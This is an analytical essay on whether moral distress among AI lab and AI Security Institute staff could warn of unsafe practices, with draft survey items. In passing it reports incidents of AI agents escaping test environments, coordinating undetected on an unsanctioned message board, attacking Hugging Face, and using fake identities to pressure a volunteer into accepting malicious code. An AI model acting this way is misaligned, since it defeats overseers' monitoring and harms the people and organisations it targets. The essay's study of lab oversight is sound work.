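The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to, and blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said the engineers worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

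The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that engineers know the right thing to do but cannot do it. This is very close to Jameton's original definition of moral distress, except that it does not include distress. An engineer who can't add a safeguard may decide that it is the company's problem and not be troubled by it. The study therefore supports two steps in the early-warning argument, that staff notice problems and that they feel blocked from correcting them. It does not show that feeling blocked distresses them, or that a questionnaire would detect that distress.

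Interviews also can't show how common the experience is, and the Manchester researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings. Even then, the findings may not apply to AI labs, because a bank engineer who worries about unfair loan decisions may face quite different obstacles from an evaluator who worries that a model could help someone attack a power grid.

For an older, more detailed study of these obstacles, Sanna Ali and three co-authors interviewed 25 tech employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, the industry's name for efforts to make AI systems fair and accountable. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) summarises the findings. Ethics staff usually had no authority to require a review, so they had to win over product teams one at a time. Some teams refused to work with them. Others called them in so close to a launch that there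 was time for only a few of the necessary fixes. Managers sometimes refused their requests to delay a launch, which is almost exactly what happened to the invented evaluator who had six days to finish her tests.

Some companies did better, requiring product teams to complete an impact assessment early on. If the product was for a sensitive use, such as bail or sentencing, the ethics team could take part in its development from start to finish. Ali thought ethics staff might have more authority under this arrangement, but warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise. The difference between companies suggests that the obstacles were largely avoidable, so distress over them would reflect how the organisation is run.

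The study is from 2023, and the interviewees worked at companies with at least 6,000 staff. OpenAI and Anthropic were both much smaller at the time, so the findings are about large technology companies and may not apply to labs that have grown since.

Only one of the interview studies comes close to describing how people felt. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners about bias in AI systems. Many said ethical standards were weakly enforced. They often had to justify their fairness work in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance metrics, and their early intentions to design responsibly became diluted over time. The supplementary findings include "ethical fatigue".

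This fatigue could be moral distress, burnout or both, and nine interviews without a questionnaire aren't enough to tell which. If it means that people stop caring after losing the same argument many times, it resembles the numbness in Epstein and Hamric's model, and a survey of current distress would miss it.

### Press reports

Reports of worried lab employees go back at least to 2024, when the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks that the US State Department had commissioned. Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps*, a brief summary of press coverage that appears to concern this report, lists the employees' main worries: that their labs gave safety too little priority, that incentives drove risky decisions, and that they would lose influence if they spoke out.

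That last worry differs from the fear of retribution that the MMD-HP covers. A researcher might keep quiet about a rushed test in March so that managers will still listen to her in June, when a more dangerous model is due. She could still have moral-tension distress even though nobody has threatened her and she may think silence is the responsible choice.

More recently, on 22 September 2026, the Financial Times reported that several people at the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave for mental health reasons or had professional counselling. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we building a monster?"; 이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, retold the story. Four people familiar with the matter attributed the strain to the intense testing that staff do before each new generation of models comes out, and to the technology improving and spreading faster than staff had expected.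 The article's headline adds that AI developers have been taking sick leave and resigning one after another.

The Institute is a government body that tests the labs' models, not a lab. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents in one of its tests that summer tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Long hours of testing can cause burnout, and rapid progress in AI can cause fear, even when nothing prevents staff from doing what they think is right. But the Institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so one of its testers could easily come to believe that a release was wrong and have no way to prevent it. Finding out whether this had happened would require asking the staff what they had wanted to do and what had stopped them.

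The most serious report about the labs themselves, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), appeared two months later. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

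In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also pointed out that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Much of what Mills describes is fear about a decision that executives have not yet made. The employees think certain models are too dangerous to release, and the companies have not released them. If executives overruled these employees, they would face an obstacle as well as a fear. Those who want training to stop are already closer to moral distress, because training continues and some of them may be working on it. An engineer who is improving a model she thinks nobody should build is already in conflict with her conscience, whether or not the model is released.

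Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence that the concern exists at both companies, but it can't show whether 10% or 60% of employees share it. Mills also didn't compare the two labs with a third where staff were calm, and Boeing's survey is hard to interpret for the same reason.

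### What people said when they resigned

Public resignations are vivid and easy to read too much into. A resignation letter contains the reasons its writer chose to publish, and it seldom describes how the writer felt at work. Nobody can tell from the letter whether the writer had moral distress. Readers can only judge whether the stated reasons most resemble an obstacle to doing what the writer thought was right, a disagreement over the company's strategy, or a general fear of what AI may do.

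| Who left | Stated reasons | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | He had long disagreed with leaders about priorities, and his team had struggled to get enough computing power for safety research | Disagreement over strategy, and possibly moral constraint |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The world is in peril from several connected crises, and it is hard to let values govern actions | Unclear, because he did not say why he was leaving |
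| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | She had "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising | Disagreement over strategy |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build superintelligence and neither is acting responsibly | Disagreement over strategy, and general fear |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | People are not in control of how AI is developing | General fear |
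| Joe Benton, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies invest too little in safety, and one could lose control of its systems without the public knowing | Disagreement over strategy, and general fear |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | The company hurries from launch to launch without the care that the work needs | Disagreement over strategy |

None of the seven clearly described moral constraint, though Leike came closest. He had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future, much more capable systems under control, and he wrote on X that a shortage of computing power had made the team's research harder and harder to do. That put him in much the same position as a nurse without enough beds. If he believed he had a duty to do the research, the shortage was a moral constraint. But the reason he gave most directly for leaving was that his disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about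 the company's core priorities had reached a breaking point.

Robinson's reasons are the most relevant to safety culture. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and explained his departure in an essay for The Atlantic. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026), a forum post, quotes a press report on the essay. Robinson thought that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted AI firms to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. His complaint is about what an organisation does when safety and speed compete. The quoted passages do not describe anyone preventing him from doing his own job properly, so they are not evidence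 of moral-constraint distress.

Hitzig also objected to a company decision. According to CNN, she was troubled that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motives. She warned that advertising built on those records could manipulate users in ways nobody yet understood. She may have tried to stop the plan and failed, which would make her case one of moral conflict, but CNN did not report what she did about her objection inside OpenAI.

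Sharma's letter is the hardest to classify. He had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, and he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which on its own sounds like moral distress. But CNN reports that he referred to the company only vaguely and did not say why he was leaving. The Independent notes that the danger he described was "not just from AI, or bioweapons", and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reports that he was leaving partly to write poetry. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) groups him with others who left "over ethical concerns", though it notes that their exact reasons varied. Someone who read only that summary would probably see Sharma's departure as a protest against Anthropic's practices, but he did not say it was.

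The choice of summary matters for Coxon too. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His posts expressed both a concern that AI could cause human extinction and a belief that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, give the first as his reason for resigning, which makes it sound like general fear. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, gives the second, which makes it sound like a dispute over strategy.

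Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that the researcher thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, OpenAI's staff would have less moral distress than Anthropic's, since people who don't see a danger can't be distressed about failing to prevent it. A low distress score at OpenAI would then be a bad sign. This is one former employee's view of two large companies, but it shows why someone comparing labs would need to know what their staff believe as well as how distressed they are.

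*一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Engels's and Benton's reasons for leaving for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Engels had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, and recent incidents had made him more worried. He said there were "no adults in the room". He also turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, so his complaint was more about the whole industry than his own employer. Benton wanted to work from outside to make sure the public understood the risks, but someone who leaves because another job looks more useful may feel no distress about the old one.

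In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to CNN's summary, OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Her opposition to the plan fits the pattern of moral conflict in the other cases, but the two sides disagree about whether it played any part in her departure.

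### How much can resignations show?

The people who explain their resignations in public are a small and unusual group. If 400 people left a lab in a year and three published their reasons, more than 99% would have given no public explanation. Some of the others will have left for better pay or to start companies, and some may have had stronger moral objections than anyone who spoke publicly. Contracts can also keep people quiet. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount that in 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing staff to promise not to criticise it or else lose equity they had already earned. The company quickly apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

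Larger counts of departures avoid relying on a few vivid letters, but they don't show why people left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) had left by August 2024. Departures on that scale from one specialised group are worth investigating whatever the cause. They would also make surveys of the group from before and after very hard to compare, because of the survivor effect. In February 2026 two of xAI's co-founders quit within 24 hours, leaving the company with half of its founders. CNN could not establish why they left. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", so some of the departures may not have been voluntary.

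### People who are afraid and stay

Many lab employees have expressed alarm without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for government help to build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

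Two senior Anthropic employees also publicly supported some of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said he was speaking for himself.

These statements are strong evidence of fear, but fear has been common in the field for years, so it is a poor sign that something has recently gone wrong at a particular company. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent already gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

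If Marks is right about seniority, the labs also differ from most hospital cases of moral distress, in which someone more powerful disagrees with the distressed person. At a lab whose chief executive has signed the same statement as the staff, an employee and her boss may agree about the danger and both feel unable to do much about it. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

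That would still be a constraint in the broad sense, but no single lab could remove it without giving up its place in the race. It resembles a national shortage of nurses more than a badly planned rota. A race between companies may explain why a lab builds a dangerous model, but managers inside the lab are still responsible for deciding whether the evaluator gets six days or four weeks.

In February 2026 Axios reported that most people at the leading AI companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without harm to society or large job losses. The article gives no figures, and the mood may have changed after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of their test environments later in the year. But reporters write more about worried employees, so a reader who followed only the resignations would get a misleading picture of the rest of the staff.

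### The poll on keeping quiet

The most striking figure on AI workers comes from the weakest source, a poll published in October 2026 by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. In the poll, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited a fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% a fear of losing shares in their company. 72% said they would support a pause in developing AI capabilities. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the main results.

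The 82% figure refers to the situation behind moral-tension distress. If it were accurate, it would mean that the labs' formal complaint records miss most of what their staff are worried about.

But the question was too broad to support the headline, because it covered any concern about "safety, capability, or accuracy". The 82% would include an engineer who thought a sales presentation exaggerated how well a chatbot could summarise contracts and said nothing, or someone who kept quiet once, years ago, at a company that sells AI tools to dentists. The poll did not establish how many people at frontier labs had hidden a safety concern, and it did not measure how distressed they were.

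The percentages also can't be interpreted without knowing how many people answered, where they worked and how the agency found them. "AI worker" could mean a researcher who trains frontier models or a consultant who installs them. People who have kept quiet about something may be especially likely to answer an anonymous survey about it. If 60% of AI workers had kept quiet, and they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the poll would show 82%. A bigger sample would not correct this, because the extra respondents would be skewed in the same way.

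A marketing agency also benefits from a result that journalists will repeat, and it has less to lose from a badly designed survey than a university department does. None of this shows that the agency was dishonest, but it does make the 82% unsuitable as a baseline for an AI lab. The survey also has no comparison group. Plenty of accountants and teachers have probably kept a concern to themselves in a meeting, and if four-fifths of them have, 82% would be unremarkable.

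AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, developed a better-designed survey of lab staff with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is anonymous and open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To check that respondents really work at one of these companies, AIWI asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer and later looks for contradictory answers. Lab staff can still be difficult to reach. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees about internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

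AIWI plans to publish a report on the survey results. The survey covers what concerns staff might raise, what prevents them from speaking up, and how their companies evaluate concerns. These questions are similar to the frequency column of the MMD-HP, but the survey has no equivalent of the distress column, and AIWI has said it will not compare companies. The results could show which obstacles are common across the industry, but not whether distress is rising at a particular lab.

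## Would distress at an AI lab point to unsafe practices?

High distress at an AI lab would be a good reason to look for unsafe practices, but weak evidence that they exist. The argument for measuring distress is that staff can see dangers long before outsiders can. They work with unreleased models and know which tests the company skipped and whose objections managers overruled. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than its newest public one, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Until then, outsiders had little way of knowing what that model could do.

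Few outsiders get a close look inside AI labs, where staff work all year. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American government body with access for safety testing, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises to find out what had happened, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

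Waiting for accidents is also a poor way to judge a lab, because serious ones are rare and a single one could be enormous. Suppose a lab has released 20 models without a serious accident. Its risk could still be as high as 14% per release, since a lab with that risk would have no serious accidents in 20 releases about 5% of the time. Outsiders also can't count on hearing about every accident. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and that it was "not alone in this".

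So staff are well placed to give a warning, but it is much less clear that their distress would be about unsafe practices, or that unsafe practices would always distress them.

### Distress with other causes

People at AI labs may be upset about things other than safety testing. They may be overworked or object to a military contract. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to test advertisements on ChatGPT, as Al Jazeera's *Why are experts sounding the alarm on AI risks?* recounts. Others are afraid of AI. Axios reported that Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X in February 2026, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". Any of these could raise a team's average distress score even if its safety tests were excellent.

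The obvious way to find out whether distress points to unsafe practices is to ask people what is distressing them. "We cut the test short" and "I hate the advertisements" are easy to tell apart, and only the first is a reason to check the testing schedule. Asking works less well when people don't know the cause themselves. An evaluator who has slept five hours a night for a month may sincerely blame the release process for distress that comes mostly from tiredness.

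Some of the other causes of distress also bear on safety. Overwork is dangerous in a team that checks models for dangerous abilities, just as it is on a hospital ward. Advertising is further from safety, but if staff raise a serious ethical objection to it and managers don't answer, they may expect the same silence when they object to a release. That would be a reason to ask about safety objections, but it would not show that anyone had ignored one.

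### Labs hire different people

A lab whose staff worry about AI may have more distress than a careless lab whose staff don't. The best evidence of how widely AI researchers' views differ is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the University College London (UCL) team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses.

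Only 9% of these researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey. About 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, as their single biggest worry about AI. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%).

The 3% would not include someone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction but worries more about misuse, which is already happening. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control. The survey took place two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, so views may have changed since.

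AI researchers' main worries varied more with their beliefs about the future of AI than with where they worked. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that the share most worried about existential risk was similar in universities and industry. But among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or control, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of the first group were most worried about hype, compared with 10% of the second. A lab trying to build artificial general intelligence probably attracts people who think it is coming, so its staff may start out more worried than other AI researchers.

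The survey can't show how worried the staff of any particular lab are. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest came from across industry and government. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

An invented example shows how much hiring could matter. Suppose worried people score 4 on the Moral Distress Thermometer under normal conditions and calm people score 1. A careful lab where 80% of staff are worried would average 3.4, and a careless lab where 20% are worried would average 1.6. If the careless lab then halved its testing time and everyone's score rose by a point, its average would be 2.6, still well below the careful lab's.

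Ranking labs by distress would therefore be a mistake. Comparing each lab with its own past works better, because it would show a one-point rise at the careless lab and no change at the careful one. But hiring can distort this comparison too. If the careful lab hired a large sales team and its share of worried staff fell to 60%, its average distress would fall from 3.4 to 2.8 with no improvement in safety. Following the same people over time avoids both this problem and the survivor effect.

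News about AI can also raise everyone's distress score at once. If one team's score rises by three points after a frightening headline and every other team's rises by one, the extra two points are worth asking about.

Worried staff may notice a rushed test that calmer colleagues would accept. The lab would then miss fewer unsafe practices, but it would also have to investigate more false alarms.

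### When the obstacle is the race

Some of the pressure on lab staff comes from outside the company. In September 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay arguing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep developing AI responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the chief executives of frontier companies also called for a slowdown that month.

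If even the leaders feel trapped, an engineer's distress may reveal more about the industry than about her employer. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a personal blog post, for example, raises the concern that market competition and the need to pay off debts and justify high valuations are driving the two leading companies. The US government has not offered a way out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

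But a company in a race still makes choices. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in, so competition had not made pausing impossible. Competition may have made pausing harder before anything had gone wrong, when an early warning would matter most.

Companies also help set the rules they compete under. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A law that required audits of every lab would reduce the advantage of skipping safety work, so a company that opposes one can't blame its staff's distress entirely on its competitors. There may be good reasons to oppose a particular bill, so the lobbying alone does not prove bad faith.

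Comparing scores across teams could help to separate the two causes, because the race affects a whole company and probably its rivals as well. If four teams are preparing for the same release date and only one becomes distressed, the race is an unlikely explanation for the difference, and the lab should ask what is happening on that team. If all four become distressed together, comparing them can't show whether the cause is the race or something else, such as a decision by the chief executive.

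### Why calm staff may not mean a safe lab

Low distress is what a lab would hope to see if its practices were good. Unfortunately, several bad situations would produce the same score.

Indifference could keep staff at an unsafe lab from feeling distress. About two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. The others disagreed or took no side. O'Donovan and colleagues also saw some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how people use it. A researcher who thinks this way might watch her company release a dangerous model and feel no distress, because she does not think it is her job to stop it.

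Staff may also have become used to unsafe practices. Suppose a lab used to spend four weeks on a safety test, then three, then two, and now spends six days. The people who remember four weeks have argued about it so often that they no longer get upset. Those who joined last year think the test normally takes six days. A survey would find little distress, even though the test is less than a quarter of its original length.

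Or staff may not know about the danger. This is probably the hardest case to fix, because asking staff how they feel can't reveal a problem that nobody has seen.

Measuring distress can help a lab find some problems even if it misses others, but the lab should not use low distress as proof of safety. Asking staff what they have seen would also catch some problems that questions about distress miss. An evaluator who has grown numb can still report that the last test took six days, and so can a newcomer who sees nothing wrong with that. Neither kind of question helps with a danger that staff don't know about, for which the lab needs technical monitoring.

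### OpenAI's 2024 departures and the Hugging Face break-in

If distress among lab staff gives early warning, past complaints should have pointed to failures that happened later. OpenAI is the most tempting case to cite.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns, having said that his safety team struggled to get enough computing power |
| August 2024 | A former researcher estimates that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence have left |
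| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and independent investigators publish reports on the attack |

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have, while trying to get past a common test of hacking ability. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that OpenAI's developers did not detect the agents' coordinated efforts to escape.

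Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, complained about its priorities and his team's computing power. He did not mention how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents, which later failed during a test. The 2024 departures still look like a warning in hindsight, because Leike had worked on keeping AI systems under control and OpenAI later lost control of some. More computing power for his team might have led to better ways of controlling agents, or it might have gone into research unrelated to how OpenAI ran its hacking tests.

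He also resigned 26 months before the attack, too early for his warning to point to that particular event. OpenAI could have used the warning to review how it funded safety research, but not to decide which test to stop in July 2026. By then, many of the people who had been most worried in 2024 had left, so a staff survey would have missed them.

AI systems at Anthropic and Meta also broke out of their test environments and gained internet access without permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they wanted a more responsible approach, according to a story carried by the American television station KEYT. Their company still failed to contain its agents, so OpenAI's priorities in 2024 are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Axios reports that the researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack think better security controls alone won't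 prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

These comparisons have limits. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had materially different causes, and that treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong fixes. A distress score could not have distinguished between those causes.

It would be more useful to know what the staff who ran the hacking test thought in June 2026. If one of them had asked for stronger isolation and a manager had refused, that person's distress would have been an early warning, and a survey that month might have caught it. If everyone believed that the agents were properly isolated, the survey would have found no such distress. No published account seems to settle this, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not disclosed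 some matters.

### Stress and an incident at the AI Security Institute

At AISI the reported distress and the failure were only weeks apart, but the distress became public second.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | AISI publishes findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announces the model |
| 25–28 July | During a hacking test, AI agents act against real people and organisations |
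| 28 July | AISI's security team notices unusual data transfers, and AISI contains the incident within about an hour |
| Early August | AISI discloses the incident |
| 22 September | The Financial Times reports that several staff have taken leave for mental health reasons or had counselling |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it has tightened security and can resume most of its testing |

The date of the newspaper report does not show when the distress began. Staff may have been struggling since the spring, in which case a survey could have detected the distress before July. Or the incident may have caused much of the strain, since AISI had to investigate it, audit past tests and rebuild its security. The complaints that the Electronic Times retold, about intense testing and rapid AI progress, could apply to the months before or after the incident.

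Neither of those complaints mentions the practice that failed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents open internet access to show what a real attacker could do. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond their task, and in the worst case one created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

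AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It describes such settings as common practice among evaluators. People are rarely distressed by what they and their profession consider normal. Unless somebody at AISI had objected and been overruled, even a perfect measure of moral distress would probably have missed this practice.

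Distress about workload might have been a more useful signal. A team racing to finish the next test has little time to reconsider how it set up the last one. AISI also found that some of its instructions to the agents were wrong, which is the sort of mistake tired people make. If overwork contributed to either problem, a high distress score could have led AISI to the right team, even though staff would have complained about their hours rather than internet access. AISI does not blame overwork in its report, so this is only a possibility.

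AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designs them.

### How many alarms would be false?

Neither case shows how often distress would give a correct warning, and no lab has published the data needed to work that out. An invented example can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose that 10% of teams at AI labs have an unsafe practice, and that a survey finds high distress in 70% of those teams and in 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 teams, the results would be:

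| | High distress | Low distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe practice | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No unsafe practice | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 alarms, 70 are true, so the positive predictive value is 28%. Most alarms are false, even though distress is far more common on unsafe teams, because there are nine times as many safe teams. Of the 750 teams with low distress, 30 (4%) have an unsafe practice.

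Changing the assumptions shows how much damage each difficulty could do:

| What changes | High distress on unsafe teams | High distress on other teams | Alarms that are true | Quiet teams that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 20% | 28% | 4% |
| Fear of AI spreads through every team | 85% | 60% | 14% | 4% |
| Half of the distressed unsafe teams go numb | 35% | 20% | 16% | 8% |
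| Only 2% of teams have an unsafe practice | 70% | 20% | 7% | 1% |
| An alarm counts only if staff link their distress to a safety practice | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |

The last row shows why it helps to ask people what is distressing them. In this example, asking removes three-quarters of the false alarms, but it also misses some real ones, because a few people on unsafe teams blame something else for their distress.

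The original 70% and 20% may be too optimistic. In the meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries was −0.24. If distress and unsafe practices were linked only that strongly, and the survey still flagged a quarter of all teams, about 16% of flagged teams and 8% of unflagged teams would have an unsafe practice. Flagged teams would then be about twice as likely as unflagged teams to have one, instead of seven times as likely.

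Even so, the survey could save a lot of work. On the original figures, a lab with 40 teams would have about four with an unsafe practice. The survey would flag ten teams, and a lab that looked into those ten would find about three of the four. Ten teams chosen at random would include only about one.

The same figures show why a lab should investigate a high score but not treat it as proof. If executives assumed that every flagged team had done something wrong, they would be mistaken about seven of the ten. A mistaken flag does much less harm if the lab first asks the team what is distressing them and then checks the test records.

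How much effort an investigation deserves depends on what the team does. When 28% of alarms are true, investigating one is worthwhile if finding an unsafe practice is worth at least 3.6 times the effort (1 ÷ 0.28). For a quiet team, where 4% of alarms are true, it would have to be worth at least 25 times the effort (1 ÷ 0.04). Finding an unsafe practice isn't worth that much on most teams, but it probably is on one that is about to approve the release of a model that could help people attack a power grid.

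## What could an AI lab measure?

To test the early-warning argument, a lab could ask staff to answer a short questionnaire every quarter and a single question every month, then compare the answers with records of what happened at work. Nobody has tried this proposed design, and its scores and examples are invented unless a source is named.

### Ten draft items

The quarterly questionnaire would use the format of the *Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP)*. Staff would rate frequency and distress from 0 to 4. The MMD-HP's patient, team and system levels would become task, team and company levels.

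| Level | Draft item | Closest situation on the MMD-HP |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1. Someone cut my testing time before a release to less than I thought was safe | Putting productivity ahead of patient care |
| Task | 2. I signed off on work that I did not think was ready | Taking part in care one disagrees with, for fear of a lawsuit |
| Task | 3. I ran a test without the isolation or monitoring I thought it needed | None |
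| Task | 4. I had to judge a risk that I did not feel qualified to judge | Caring for patients one does not feel qualified to care for |
| Team | 5. Someone softened a risk finding in a way I thought was misleading | Seeing staff give a patient or family false hope |
| Team | 6. I raised a safety concern and got no answer | Administrators failing to act on a problem that harms care |
| Team | 7. I kept a serious safety concern to myself | Fearing retribution for speaking up |
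| Company | 8. The company released a model before finishing a safety check that its own rules require | Seeing a violation of standards and lacking support to report it |
| Company | 9. I lacked the staff or computing power for safety work I thought was necessary | Lacking equipment or beds |
| Company | 10. The person responsible for the release date decided whether my testing was complete | Working within power hierarchies that harm care |

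Several of these items resemble real complaints. Jan Leike's account of his team's shortage of computing power at OpenAI would fit item 9. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that fits items 1 and 6. The newspaper reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. It also reported that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. A survey before the attack might therefore have picked up these concerns, although they may not have been about how OpenAI isolated its agents.

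The MMD-HP labels only the ends of its frequency scale, "never" and "very frequently", and sets no time period. A lab should instead ask about the past three months and define every point: never, once, twice, three to five times, and more than five times. Otherwise an evaluator who worked on two releases, both with shortened tests, would have to guess whether that counts as "very frequently".

Each item should also describe only one thing. The MMD-HP item about violations combines seeing a violation with lacking the support to report it, so a nurse who sees violations every day but feels free to report them should answer "never". For the same reason, item 7 doesn't mention fear, since some people keep quiet to save their influence for a bigger decision.

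### Why the items name events

The items describe events at work rather than feelings towards AI, which depend on who a lab hires and what is in the news. Staff should give "Someone cut my testing time" a frequency rating above zero only if it has happened to them.

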